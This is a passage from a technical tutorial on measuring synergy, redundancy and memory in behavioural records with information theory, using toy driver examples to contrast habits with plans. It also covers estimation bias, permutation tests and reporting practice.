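Whether this driver's behaviour is mostly synergistic therefore depends on the choice of measure. Gomes and Figueiredo consider 0.5 bits too high when a different measure produces it, because if one cue is absent the other makes no difference, and at least one is absent on three evenings in four. But the sign is out on half of all evenings, and the parking space then determines which of two equally likely actions the driver takes. This provides 1 bit on those evenings, or 0.5 bits on average. Both arguments are correct about the driver, but they differ on how much of the second cue's contribution to count as synergy.

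### Why subtracting the sum fails

It would be simpler to subtract the sum of the single-cue amounts from the total. Rearranging the equations shows what this gives:

I(A; C₁,C₂) − I(A; C₁) − I(A; C₂) = S − R

Subtracting the information each display gives alone from what both give together leaves synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. Suppose a driver passes two displays, each with an arrow and a light. The arrows always agree, while the lights are independent. The driver turns the way the arrows point and takes the fast lane if the lights match. The tester records the turn and the lane as one action, so there are four equally likely actions and 2 bits to predict. Each display alone gives the turn, which is 1 bit, but no information about the lane. The subtraction gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

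A driver who takes the turn from one display and the lane from the other also scores zero, this time because each display provides a unique bit. Griffith and Koch's measure distinguishes this driver from the one who compares the lights. The union information is 1 bit for the driver who compares the lights, which leaves 1 bit of synergy, and 2 bits for the driver who reads the displays separately, which leaves none.

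With more than two cues, the subtraction gets worse because it removes shared information several times. Suppose the record at the bakery also includes an app that announces the sign whenever it is out. The subtraction now gives 0.811 − 3 × 0.311 = −0.123 bits, down from 0.189, even though the driver hasn't changed and the app's announcement contains nothing new. Griffith and Koch's measure still gives 0.5, since duplicating a cue changes neither the total nor the union. This makes their measure useful for behavioural records, which often contain the same event in several forms.

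An additional cue that isn't a copy can reduce the synergy, even to zero. Suppose a dashboard light comes on whenever the red and green lamps match. That light alone predicts the turn, so the union information rises to 1 bit and the synergy disappears, even if the driver never looks at the dashboard and still compares the lamps. The synergy also disappears if the tester logs the two lamps as a single event with four possible values, because a single source can't be synergistic with itself. A synergy score therefore depends on the list of cues, and a tester should choose that list before looking at the scores.

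### Are habits redundant and plans synergistic?

There are two good reasons to expect the pattern that Pandžić and colleagues describe. Habits tend to form in stable settings, where cues occur together, as in Gardner and colleagues' example of arriving at work. Planning often requires combining separate facts. Suppose the shop a driver needs is sometimes in the north of town and sometimes in the south, and a diversion sometimes swaps where the two roads lead. Left is correct if the shop is in the north and the roads are as usual, or if it is in the south and the roads are swapped. If the two facts vary independently with even odds, neither alone predicts which way a driver who plans correctly will turn, but together they provide 1 bit of synergistic information about the turn.

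The driver with the red and green lamps has the same probabilities. Suppose this driver has practised for a thousand evenings, responds to each pair of lamps without thinking, and carries on when the destination no longer matters. This behaviour is a habit by the criteria of devaluation and positive evidence of a cue, and its coupling is entirely synergistic. A stored response can have a complex cue, and here four stored responses, one for each combination of lamps, are enough.

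The four-rule agent that Akam and colleagues simulated in the two-step task is similar, since it doesn't plan either. If the two rooms are equally common and reward is as common as no reward in each, room and reward together give 1 bit of information about the agent's next choice, and neither gives any alone.

A planner may need only one cue. Suppose a board at the edge of town shows which of two roads is closed. Each evening, a driver works out that the other road is the only way home and takes it. The board predicts every turn, so its 1 bit is unique information and the synergy is zero. If the radio also announces the closure, the bit becomes redundant and the driver has the profile expected of a habit, even though the driver would respond at once to a change of destination.

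The surroundings also affect the score, even when the agent's rule stays the same. Suppose the bakery starts putting its sign out mostly on quiet evenings, so that the sign and a free parking space are both present or both absent nine times in ten, although each still occurs half the time. The driver still stops under the same conditions. Coupling rises from 0.81 to 0.99 bits. On Griffith and Koch's measure, synergy falls from 0.5 to 0.23 bits and redundancy rises from 0.31 to 0.76 bits, so the synergistic share drops from 62% to 24%.

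This weakens the argument from stable settings. If habits score as redundant because they form where cues occur together, a planner in the same setting may do so too. For a fair comparison, both agents must face the same cues with the same frequencies. Better still, the tester could vary the cues independently, for example by putting the bakery's sign out at random. Any difference in synergy would then come from how the agents respond.

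The claim may still hold as a tendency if people plan more often when they need to combine facts and form habits more often when one cue is enough. But that would be a finding about when people plan, and a tester couldn't use it to classify an individual action.

### Synergy inside brains and networks

Measurements inside the agent provide some evidence for a link between synergy and flexible behaviour. Alexandra Proca and colleagues reported in 2024 that artificial neural networks became more synergistic as they learned several different tasks, and that the networks relied especially on synergistic units for tasks that required combining sources of input. Etienne Combrisson and colleagues used magnetoencephalography to record the magnetic fields of active neurons while people learned how their actions affected outcomes. They found that pairs, triplets and quadruplets of brain regions carried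 synergistic information about how much the learner's uncertainty had fallen.

Both results fit the idea that flexible, goal-directed learning involves combining information, but the choice of measure matters here too. Gomes and Figueiredo list 2022 work by Proca and colleagues among applications of redundancy measures that compare how much information each source provides, regardless of whether it is the same information. If one lamp determines a driver's turn and an independent lamp determines the lane, Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though each lamp determines a different part of the action. Some of the synergy measured this way in networks could therefore be information that different units carry separately.

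Even with a perfect measure, synergy inside an agent wouldn't imply synergy in its behaviour, because the sources inside a network are its units, while the sources in a behavioural test are events in the environment.

Suppose a network turns left when a lamp is lit and right when it is not. One of its units stores a random bit, and another stores whether that bit matches the lamp's state. Neither unit alone gives any information about the turn, but together they determine it. The units therefore have 1 bit of synergy about the action, while the behaviour has none because the lamp alone predicts every turn.

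The reverse can also happen, as in another network that compares the red and green lamps and then copies the answer into ten units, each of which can produce the turn alone. The units carry fully redundant information about the action, perhaps to protect against damage, while the lamps carry fully synergistic information about it. An observer who records only events and actions therefore can't infer synergy among the units from synergy among the lamps. Evidence for the behavioural claim would have to come from measuring synergy between cues and actions in agents that a separate test had shown to be goal-directed.

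### A limit that applies to two cues

Mathematicians have shown that no future measure can have all the properties that researchers want. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove this for three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

- No part is negative.
- The parts don't change when the tester relabels the outcomes.
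- The parts obey a chain rule for the action, so that redundancy about two actions equals redundancy about one, plus redundancy about the other once the first is known.

Any two of these are compatible, but no measure can satisfy all three, even with only two cues.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the driver sees both the red and green lamps when leaving the car park, turns left at the church if the red lamp was lit, and later turns left at the bridge if the two lamps matched. How much redundant information do the lamps give about the two turns?

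We start with the turn at the church. The green lamp gives no information about it, so the lamps share none. Once that turn is known, the red lamp is known too and can add nothing about the turn at the bridge. The lamps therefore share no information there either, and the total redundancy is zero.

If the tester lists the bridge first, neither lamp alone gives any information about that turn, so there is no redundancy. But once the observer knows whether the lamps matched, each lamp reveals the other, so either one determines the turn at the church, which gives 1 bit of redundancy. The driver and the record are the same, and only the order of the tester's list has changed.

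Allowing negative parts doesn't necessarily resolve the contradiction. Matthias and colleagues show that it remains even if the ban on negative parts is replaced with two much weaker requirements: a cue that gives no information about the action must share none with the other cue, and two cues that each determine the action must share all of the information about it.

Liardi and colleagues prove a closely related result, that no measure following Williams and Beer's basic rules for redundancy can obey the chain rule. One of these rules is that adding a source can't increase the information all the sources share. For two cues, the chain rule is the only one of the 20 properties in their analysis that known results force such a measure to give up. No existing measure has all the other 19. The two-source version of Griffith and Koch's measure, which Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced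 independently, has 16, more than any other.

Because the chain rule no longer holds, a tester who scores single turns would call this driver synergistic at the bridge, but one who scores whole routes would not. The lamps give 1 bit of synergy about the turn at the bridge on Griffith and Koch's measure, but none about the two turns together. The pair of turns reveals exactly which lamps were lit, so each lamp contributes 1 unique bit, leaving no synergy. Gomes and Figueiredo describe the same drop from 1 bit to zero when the target changes from a comparison of two bits to a full copy of them.

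Some measures keep the chain rule, but they allow negative parts. Their inventors interpret a negative part as misinformation, like the negative local values in the measure of control. These measures may be suitable for adding up scores along a route, but not for claiming what share of a habit's coupling is redundant, because shares have no clear meaning when some parts are negative.

### Limits that begin with three cues

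Two cues give three equations and four parts. Three cues give seven equations and 18 parts, because the parts now include, for instance, information available either from one cue alone or from the other two together. Four cues give 15 equations and 166 parts.

Adding a third lamp leads to further contradictions. Suppose an amber lamp lights up whenever exactly one of the red and green lamps is lit. The driver has four routes home and takes a different one for each of the four patterns the lamps can show. The route has an entropy of 2 bits. Each lamp gives 1 bit about it, and any two lamps determine it completely.

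Any two of the lamps are independent, so the route is in effect a copy of two unrelated bits. Many researchers think that two independent sources should share no information about a copy of themselves. If so, the three lamps provide three separate bits about a route that contains only two. Johannes Rauh and colleagues found this problem in 2014, and Matthias and colleagues have since shown that it follows from weaker assumptions. With three or more sources, no measure can avoid negative parts, stay the same under relabelling and keep independent sources from sharing information about their copy, although Griffith and Koch's measure does all three with two sources.

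Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, trace the conflict to the assumption that parts add up to the whole. When the target is a copy of three variables, they correct the sum by leaving out one of the three equal synergistic parts, which reduces it from 3 bits to the correct 2 in the lamp example. But they also show that, given the usual rules for redundancy and the rule about copies, no fixed selection of parts adds up to the total for every set of three sources and every target.

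*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) extends this from sums to any formula. The proof uses two systems, which can be represented as two versions of a town with three displays and three junctions. For each junction, a different display gives the correct turn directly, and an observer can also work out the turn from the other two displays together. In one version, the three turns are independent, and the displays give 3 bits about the route. In the other, the last turn is left exactly when the other two differ, so the displays give only 2 bits. The list of parts is the same for both versions, with 1 bit for each junction, so no formula can produce both totals from it.

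The result depends on assigning the parts junction by junction, according to which displays reveal each turn. Lyu and colleagues regard this as the intended meaning of the parts. A measure that assigns the parts differently can avoid the result. For example, the parts of Williams and Beer's original measure add up to the total by definition for any number of sources. However, those parts no longer show which displays reveal which turns, and the information was divided to show this.

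These results for three or more cues don't undermine the complexity measure of Pandžić and colleagues, which needs only the total and the union information. Griffith and Koch's union information is defined for any number of cues and always gives a synergy between zero and the total. For the driver with three lamps and four routes, the total and the union are both 2 bits, so the synergy is zero and no contradiction arises.

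The claim that a habit's coupling is mostly redundant is harder to test. Subtracting the synergy from the total leaves redundant and unique information mixed together. Separating them for three or more cues requires the fuller decomposition, to which the contradictions apply. With that many cues, a tester can therefore measure how much an action depends on combinations of them, but has no agreed way to measure how much of the remaining information is redundant.

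### What a tester should report

The plain mutual information for each cue and for the cues together is free of these disputes, and a tester should always report it. Readers who prefer another definition of synergy can't recalculate everything from those figures, but for two cues they can find the range that any measure without negative parts must respect:

max[0, I(A; C₁,C₂) − I(A; C₁) − I(A; C₂)] ≤ S ≤ I(A; C₁,C₂) − max[I(A; C₁), I(A; C₂)]

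The range of possible synergy is a single point for the driver with the sign and the app (0 bits) and for the driver who compares the lamps (1 bit), so a tester can conclude that these two differ without choosing a measure. For the bakery, the range is 0.189 to 0.5 bits when the sign and the parking space are independent, and 0 to 0.234 bits when they agree nine times in ten. These ranges overlap slightly, so the equations alone don't establish that the synergy fell. A tester who says it did is relying on a particular measure and should name it.

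One option with many cues is to sort them into two groups and treat each group as a single source. For a test of planning, a natural division is between past and present, such as this morning's request for toilet paper and whether the shop is open now. The two-source equations then apply, and synergy between the groups means that the action depends on combining something from the past with something in the present. However, this method doesn't count synergy between cues in the same group. If the red and green lamps both belong to the present group, the measured synergy is zero for the driver who compares them.

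The tester should also state whether the cues occurred together and how the record defines an action, since scoring single turns and scoring whole routes can give opposite results. Liardi and colleagues recommend considering whether a measure is continuous, meaning that small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the parts. Continuity matters because the probabilities in a real record are estimates, and in a short record even an agent that ignores its cues can appear to combine them. Griffith and Koch's measure is continuous for two cues.

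## Estimating the measures from a limited record

The examples so far have used exact probabilities, but a tester has only counts. Probabilities estimated from counts differ from the true ones by chance, and on average these differences raise the estimate of mutual information, so an agent that ignores its past can appear to remember it. This error limits almost every choice a tester makes, from the length of a time step to how much history to include.

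### Why counting inflates mutual information

Suppose a driver tosses a fair coin at every junction, so past turns give no information about the next one. In a short record, six of the ten turns that followed a left were lefts, and four of the ten that followed a right were lefts. Treating these counts as probabilities gives 0.029 bits of action memory. Swapping the six and the four gives the same result. Equal splits give zero and no split gives a negative value, so errors in the counts can't cancel out.

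Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give a formula for the average error when every combination occurs many times:

bias ≈ [ Σ (Rₛ − 1) − (R − 1) ] / (2N ln 2)

Here N is the number of samples, R is the number of actions that can occur, and Rₛ is the number that can occur after history s. The sum runs over all histories. With two possible actions, k past actions make 2ᵏ histories, and the numerator becomes 2ᵏ − 1. For three past actions and 100 samples, the bias is 7/138.6, or about 0.05 bits. The table also shows a year of commuting with 2,300 turns.

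| Past actions included | Histories | Bias with 100 turns (bits) | Bias with 2,300 turns (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.4 | 0.32 |

A bias of 7.4 bits is impossible, because a choice between two actions has at most 1 bit of entropy. The formula fails because most histories never occur. For the driver with the coin, counting would give about 0.95 bits, because roughly nine in ten of the observed histories occur only once and each of these seems to determine the turn that followed it. No correction can fix this estimate, so the tester needs a shorter history or a longer record.

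### Choosing the time step

Each step should ideally contain one decision, which for the driver means one junction. Shorter steps capture the order of events better, but they can record one decision many times. Suppose a person steering a boat tosses a coin every ten seconds to choose left or right, and the tester logs the direction every second. The direction then matches the previous second's 95% of the time, so one past step gives 0.71 bits about the next, although every decision is random. The tester can detect this by recalculating the score only at moments when the agent could have changed course. If most of the information from past steps disappears, the steps were too short.

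Longer steps reduce this repetition but can put a cue and the response to it in the same step. If a step covers a whole drive home, the record no longer shows whether a traffic jam came before or after a turn. If steps often contain several actions, they may be too long.

### Grouping actions and events

Fine categories preserve detail, while coarse ones leave more samples in each category. For synergy between two cues, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found in simulations that their corrections worked well when

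N > 4 × (number of actions) × (categories per cue)²

With two actions and one decision on each of 230 evenings, this allows five categories per cue. The tester should still check whether the score depends on the grouping. As the categories become finer, real information should level off once they capture the distinctions the agent uses, while bias keeps growing. The tester should choose the categories before seeing the scores, or use a separate part of the record to choose them.

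Coarse categories are riskier for the variables the tester holds fixed, because recording the current state too coarsely can make past actions look informative. With very fine categories, the values held fixed rarely repeat. If the tester records the exact number of cars on the road, for example, hardly any two evenings are comparable. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that no valid test can have much power in that case.

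The estimates also depend on how actions are coded. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) codes each choice as staying with the previous option or switching, and measures how well the last reward and choice predict which it will be. That suits simulated learners whose rewards change without warning. But if a driver repeats the last turn nine times in ten, independently each time, the turns have 0.53 bits of action memory when coded as left and right, and none when coded as stay and switch. The second coding gives zero because earlier stays and switches don't predict the next one.

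### Choosing how much history to include

A longer history can capture older influences, but estimation bias also makes it look more informative than it is. A tester who compares a habit model that uses one past action with a planning model that uses five would therefore favour the planning model even if the behaviour were random.

Ten years before Pandžić and colleagues made their proposal, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, developed a method that adds history one step at a time. It measures how much each step back contributes once more recent steps are known:

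M₀ = I(Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ)

M₁ = I(Aₜ₊₁; Zₜ₋₁ | Eₜ)

M₂ = I(Aₜ₊₁; Zₜ₋₂ | Eₜ, Zₜ₋₁)

and so on. Eₜ is what the agent sees just before acting, so M₀ is environment coupling. Zₜ₋₁ is the whole of the step before: what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it received. M₁ and the later terms therefore cover memory of events as well as actions.

The sum of these later terms sets a minimum on the agent's memory. Suppose the agent's memory can be in K different states. The past can affect the next action only through the memory state and what the agent sees now, and a variable with K states holds at most log₂ K bits. So

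M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + … ≤ log₂ K

If the sum is 1.3 bits, the number of memory states K must be at least 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so the agent needs at least three. This holds however its memory works. But the bound applies to the true values, and an estimate inflated from 0.9 to 1.3 bits would imply a third state that the agent may not have. The bound also holds only if the tester has recorded everything the agent currently sees.

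Dann and colleagues also prove that the bound holds for selected moments, as long as the history and the current observation determine which moments are selected. Suppose someone asks the driver each morning to visit one of four shops, chosen at random, and the request affects only which exit the driver takes from one roundabout. If that roundabout makes up a tenth of the junctions, the request contributes an average of 0.2 bits per junction, which requires only two memory states. Measured only at the roundabout, it contributes 2 bits, which requires four states.

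The result depends on when the tester measures, because an agent can carry information without using it. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to place it in, and then waits. The robot needs neither fact to wait, but it must carry 2 bits until it grasps the object and 1 bit until it places it. A tester who measured only its actions during the wait would find no memory. Li and colleagues also warn that a robot can store a fact in the position of its own body. Similarly, a driver who has moved into the left lane no longer needs to remember to turn left, and a tester who holds the lane fixed will miss the earlier plan.

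The tester should keep adding history for a few steps past the first one that contributes nothing, as far as the number of samples allows, because two steps can be informative only in combination. Suppose a driver turns left only if the lamps seen two and three junctions earlier match. The lamp from two junctions back adds nothing by itself, but the lamp from three junctions back then adds 1 bit.

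### The Atari results

To try the method, Dann and colleagues trained a neural network on each of 49 Atari games for 50 million steps. At each step, the network received the last four frames and chose the action with the highest estimated value, except 5% of the time, when it acted at random. They then recorded 10,000 plays of each game, each up to 10,000 steps long, and estimated how much the current frame and each of the three earlier ones contributed to the choice of action. How much the networks used the earlier frames differed sharply between games.

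This was a good test of the method because the experimenters knew what each network could remember. Including a fifth frame would have been a useful check because the network had no access to it. That frame could contribute nothing once the four available frames were known, so any positive estimate would have been error.

### Estimating and correcting

The simplest estimate puts the observed frequencies directly into the formulas. Dann and colleagues instead used an entropy estimator that Peter Grassberger published in 2003. If value i occurs nᵢ times among N samples, the estimate is

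H ≈ ln N − (1/N) Σ nᵢ G(nᵢ)

where G(n) is close to ln n for large counts and smaller for small ones, which partly offsets the tendency of counting to make entropy too low. The result is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The formula printed in *Memory Lens* omits the factor nᵢ. Without it, an agent that always did the same thing would have an entropy of nearly ln N instead of about zero. Dann and colleagues report that other estimators, including simple counting, gave very similar results on their large records.

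For smaller records, several corrections are available. Subtracting the bias formula is quick but requires every combination to occur many times. Another method, quadratic extrapolation, recalculates the score on halves and quarters of the record to see how it changes with sample size. If the error has the form a/N + b/N², the corrected value is

I ≈ (8 I_full − 6 I_half + I_quarter) / 3

where the last two terms are averages over the halves and quarters. A method by Ilya Nemenman and colleagues uses Bayesian inference and is harder to program, but it often performs better on sparse data. In simulations based on rat neurons, Ince and colleagues found it especially effective. If two reasonable corrections give very different answers, the record is probably too short.

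Correcting for bias is essential when comparing amounts of information, but it can weaken a test against chance. Ince and colleagues explain that corrections add random variation to the estimate. The bias affects both the real record and the shuffled ones it is compared with, so the uncorrected estimate usually detects a real relationship more often.

### Testing against chance

Dann and colleagues checked each estimate by replacing every action with one drawn at random from the network's overall action frequencies. They did this 100 times and counted a contribution as significant if it reached the 95th percentile of the resampled values. Testing three earlier frames in each of 49 games requires 147 comparisons. If no network used earlier frames, about seven of these would pass by chance even if the test worked perfectly.

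The resampling also tests the wrong hypothesis for memory, which is about whether the past matters once the current state is known. The resampled actions depend on neither the past nor the state, so an agent without memory can appear to have it. Suppose a driver makes 900 of 1,000 turns at a junction, always arriving by the same route and turning left. The other 100 are at a crossroads, where the driver arrives by a different route each time and tosses a coin to choose the turn. Since no route to the crossroads repeats, each seems to determine the turn that follows, and the route appears to add about 0.1 bits of information per turn. Grassberger's estimator doesn't remove this error.

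In the resampled records, 95% of turns are to the left everywhere, so there is much less variation at the crossroads for the routes to explain. The estimates average about 0.03 bits and almost never exceed 0.05. The estimate of 0.1 bits from the real record therefore looks significant, even though the driver remembers nothing.

The opposite error, missing real memory, is also possible. If the current state nearly determines each action, the resampled actions vary much more than the real ones and so produce more bias, which raises the threshold. The significance tests for the Atari networks could be wrong in either direction.

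Shuffling actions only among moments with the same current state tests the right hypothesis. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) describes this as a well-known solution when the state falls into categories. For the driver, the steps are:

1. Group the turns by current state, such as location and traffic.
2. Shuffle the turns within each group, leaving the histories in place.
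3. Recalculate the conditional mutual information.
4. Repeat this B times and count how many shuffled values are at least as large as the real one.
5. Calculate p = (1 + that number) / (1 + B).

At the crossroads, every shuffle again gives about 0.1 bits, so p is 1 and the false signal disappears. Łazecka, Kołodziejek and Mielniczuk (2022) proved in *Analysis of Conditional Randomisation and Permutation schemes* that these p-values are valid for any test statistic when the samples are independent. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

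Turns on the same trip are not independent, so it is safer to analyse one junction at a time and shuffle turns between trips. The tester should also check how many groups contain at least two different actions. Shuffling has no effect on groups with only one kind of action, and if these make up most of the record, a high p-value is weak evidence about whether the agent has memory.

### Null models for synergy

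Synergy needs particular care because its bias is much larger than redundancy's. Lorenz and colleagues explain that synergy depends on how often each action occurs with each pair of cues, while redundancy depends on how often it occurs with each cue separately. With R categories per cue, the bias of synergy grows roughly with R², and the bias of redundancy grows at most with R.

They compared corrected and uncorrected estimates on recordings of neurons. In 6,209 pairs from the auditory cortex of mice, averaging 140 trials per session, synergy appeared larger than redundancy before correction and smaller afterwards. In three sets of recordings, the error in synergy was about 60%, 200% and 800% of the corrected value. A tester who skipped this correction could easily mistake a habit based on redundant cues for the synergistic behaviour that Pandžić and colleagues expect of planning.

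Lorenz and colleagues recommend combining quadratic extrapolation with a shuffling correction, which shuffles the target (here, the action) relative to both cues and subtracts the synergy that remains. In their simulations, extrapolation usually overestimated synergy slightly and shuffling usually underestimated it slightly, so the two estimates give a reasonable range. Synergy that stays positive after the shuffling correction is unlikely to be due to the small sample.

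Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) show in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* that noise can change synergy's share of total coupling, which can make that share misleading for comparing agents. In one of their examples, adding noise alone turned a mostly synergistic system into a mostly redundant one. To judge whether a system's synergy is high, they instead generate many random systems with the same total information and find the proportion that have less synergy than the real one.

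The choice can reverse a conclusion. In brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin, synergy was lower than with a placebo because total information was lower. But when synergy was measured relative to random systems with the same total information, it was higher than with a placebo for all three drugs.

For two yes-or-no cues, each random system combines a simple rule, such as "act if either cue is present", with random cue frequencies and enough noise to match the total information. Liardi and colleagues caution that a null model must resemble the system under study. A tester comparing drivers on the same roads could keep the real cue frequencies and randomise only the rules, because synergy also depends on how often cues occur together.

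### Continuous measurements

Speed, steering angle and distance are continuous. The tester can sort them into bins or assume that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. The Gaussian method needs only the variances and correlations, so it works better with many variables. Under this assumption, the mutual information between two variables with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

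An estimate based on correlation misses some relationships completely. If a driver slows down equally for very light and very heavy traffic, the correlation between traffic and speed can be zero even though traffic predicts speed well. Plotting the data or comparing the result with a binned estimate would reveal the missed relationship. Lorenz and colleagues obtained very similar results from the two methods on roughly Gaussian brain recordings, once they had corrected the bias.

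Gaussian estimates are also biased when the variables have many dimensions. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) introduced a correction, but Lorenz and colleagues found that it could leave an error of 30–40% of the total information. When the action and both cues had the same number of dimensions, their own corrections worked well with more than 12 samples per dimension.

*Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) replaces the slow search in earlier Gaussian methods with a direct calculation, which makes repeated resampling practical. In responses from a human visual area, bias correction reduced average synergy from about 73 to 24 bits. According to the paper, the correction still needs validation at these sample sizes and dimensions, so the lower figure is also uncertain.

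*MINT*, a MATLAB toolbox published in 2025, calculates mutual information and several decompositions, along with null values for significance tests. It was designed for neural recordings, but the same calculations apply to actions and cues. Users still have to choose which values to shuffle.

### Checking for drift and learning

All of these estimates assume that the agent's policy stays the same throughout the record. The driver who turned left every day in March and right every day in April violates this assumption. With 20 working days in each month, action memory is zero within either month, but in the combined record, one past turn gives 0.85 bits about the next because it usually reveals the month.

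Dann and colleagues recorded networks after training had finished, so that the policy would not change during the recording. If it did change, their results describe a mixture of the old and new policies.

The tester can check for drift by comparing the first half of the record with the second, and odd weeks with even weeks. Odd and even weeks contain about the same mix of early and late behaviour, so the difference between them indicates how much variation to expect by chance. If the first and second halves differ much more than that, something probably changed. The halves must be similar in size because estimates from shorter records are more biased.

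Drift can also make a shuffle test misleading. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the condition for shuffling as exchangeability, which means that reordering the actions within a group doesn't change their joint probability. Turns from March and April aren't exchangeable, so shuffling them together would make the 0.85 bits look significant. Shuffling within each month leaves the score unchanged and removes the false result.

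To study learning, the tester can calculate the scores in successive periods of equal length. Shorter periods track changes more closely, but their estimates are more biased. For example, in an 80-trial block of the 2025 framework's simulated task, using both the last reward and the last choice to predict staying or switching adds about 0.03 bits of bias. Pooling data from many agents at the same stage of learning provides more data per estimate, but can hide differences in when each agent changed.

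### What a report of results should contain

Another tester should be able to repeat the analysis and see how much depends on the choices made. A report should include:

- the number of agents, episodes and decisions, and how often the rarest combinations occurred
- the time step, the categories and the amount of history, with results for at least one alternative to each
- the action entropy and the mutual information in bits, before and after correction, with the names of the estimator and the synergy measure
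- what the tester shuffled and held fixed, the number of shuffles, and the number of comparisons made
- the scores for early and late parts of the record
- a range of uncertainty for each score, obtained for example by drawing whole trips at random with replacement and recalculating

Resampling with replacement needs an adjustment when the tester also corrects for bias. Drawing 230 trips with replacement from a record of 230 gives only about 145 different trips, and the repeats add no new information. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* therefore bases the correction on the number of distinct data points, which made its resampled estimates more stable.

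## Habits that score as plans, and plans that score as habits

Even reliable estimates need interpreting. Pandžić and colleagues associate intention with high action memory despite low environment coupling, and habit with high coupling. But agents simple enough to score exactly show that a habit and a plan can have identical scores.

### Four records, each with two explanations

In a town laid out as a grid, a driver turns left or right at every fork. Each fork has a red lamp and a green lamp, and each lamp is on half the time, independently of all the others. The driver starts facing north, so alternating turns lead diagonally across town, to the north-west if the first turn is left and to the north-east if it is right.

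The table gives scores in bits from the second fork onwards. The "single event" column shows the endogeny measure, which is the most information that any one current event adds once the previous turn is known. This measure should be about zero for intentional action.

| Habit | Plan that produces the same record | Conflict | Coupling | Memory | Single event | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
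| Turns left if the red lamp is on, otherwise right | Knows that the red lamp shows which road is open, and takes that road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a stored response to each pair of lamps | Works out the open road from both lamps, because the green one reverses the meaning of the red one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternates, starting on either side by chance | Likes the cafés in both corners equally, picks one by chance and takes the diagonal route there | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
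| Alternates, starting left if the lamps at the first fork match and right if they differ | Knows that those two lamps together show which café has food, and takes the route there | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The driver in the third row alternates between left and right turns whatever happens. The two are equally common, so the next turn has 1 bit of entropy, all of which is removed by knowing the previous turn and none by knowing the lamps. This gives 1 bit of action memory and no coupling, the combination that Pandžić and colleagues require of intention. But if the driver is habitual, they are running an action routine and would keep alternating even if both cafés had closed.

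This routine does lack complexity. The one in the fourth row has that too, and its scores at the second fork and beyond work out as follows:

- The lamps at the current fork don't affect the turn, so conflict is 1 bit.
- The previous turn determines the next one, so memory is 1 bit.
- No current lamp adds anything once the previous turn is known. Neither of the first two lamps predicts the turn alone, either.
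- The first two lamps together determine the turn, so complexity is 1 bit.

The tester has to calculate complexity by comparing the same fork across many trips. Matching lamps lead to a left turn at the first fork and a right turn at the second, so pooling equal numbers of odd and even forks would reduce the calculated complexity to zero.

The routine lacks only a control score, because no event makes the driver's actual turn less likely. Adding a distraction changes this. Suppose an illuminated arrow at each fork points left or right at random. One time in ten, the driver follows it instead of the routine, then continues the sequence as if nothing had happened. Each turn against the arrow contributes 0.15 bits of control. Conflict is 0.99 bits, complexity is 0.76, and memory approaches 0.71 as the history grows. No single event adds more than about 0.02 bits. A routine can therefore fit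 all five parts of the profile.

Unlike a sensible planner, this driver doesn't correct course after following a wrong arrow. None of the five measures checks for such corrections, although a tester could do so separately.

### Why more data doesn't help

Without the arrows, the two drivers in the fourth row produce every possible record with the same probability. Let D be the record. By Bayes' rule,

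P(plan | D) / P(habit | D) = [P(D | plan) / P(D | habit)] × [P(plan) / P(habit)]

The ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1, so a tester who thought a plan twice as likely as a habit before seeing the record should still think so after a million trips. No calculation on the record can tell the drivers apart, including a better synergy measure or a trained classifier. That requires something outside the record, such as response times or a change of goal.

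This example rules out any general proof that high scores imply a plan. It doesn't show that habits and plans usually look alike, because the pair was constructed to match, and real drivers also differ in their mistakes and in how they react to a blocked road.

Engineers sometimes deliberately train habits to resemble plans. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) uses a framework in which habitual action depends only on the current state, while goal-directed action also depends on a plan of future states. Training reduces the divergence between the probability distributions behind the two kinds of action. If the divergence reached zero, each action would have the same probability under both in every state.

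The first row of the table shows the opposite error, a plan that scores as a habit. The planner who reads the red lamp scores zero on conflict, action memory and complexity, and a single event predicts every turn. Pandžić and colleagues expect nearly the same scores from a reflex agent.

### The scores compete with each other

The scores also limit one another. Let A be the next action, E a set of events and S the synergy of those events. Measured on the same events, conflict and coupling add up to the entropy of the action, and synergy is part of the coupling. Therefore

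H(A | E) + S ≤ H(A)

A similar limit applies to memory. Let P be the agent's past actions, and suppose they are independent of E. The chain rule then gives

I(A;P | E) = I(A;P) + I(P;E | A)

The last term can't be negative, so I(A;P) is at most I(A;P | E), which is at most H(A | E). Memory therefore can't exceed conflict. Since the sum of conflict and synergy can't exceed H(A), the sum of memory and synergy can't either.

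An agent with two actions has at most 1 bit of entropy to divide. If it gets 1 bit of synergy from the current lamps, as in the second row, its conflict and memory must be zero. An agent with more actions can score on all three. Suppose a driver alternates left and right, and chooses the fast or slow lane by comparing the lamps at each fork. With four equally likely combinations of turn and lane, the entropy is 2 bits, and the driver scores 1 bit each on conflict, memory and synergy.

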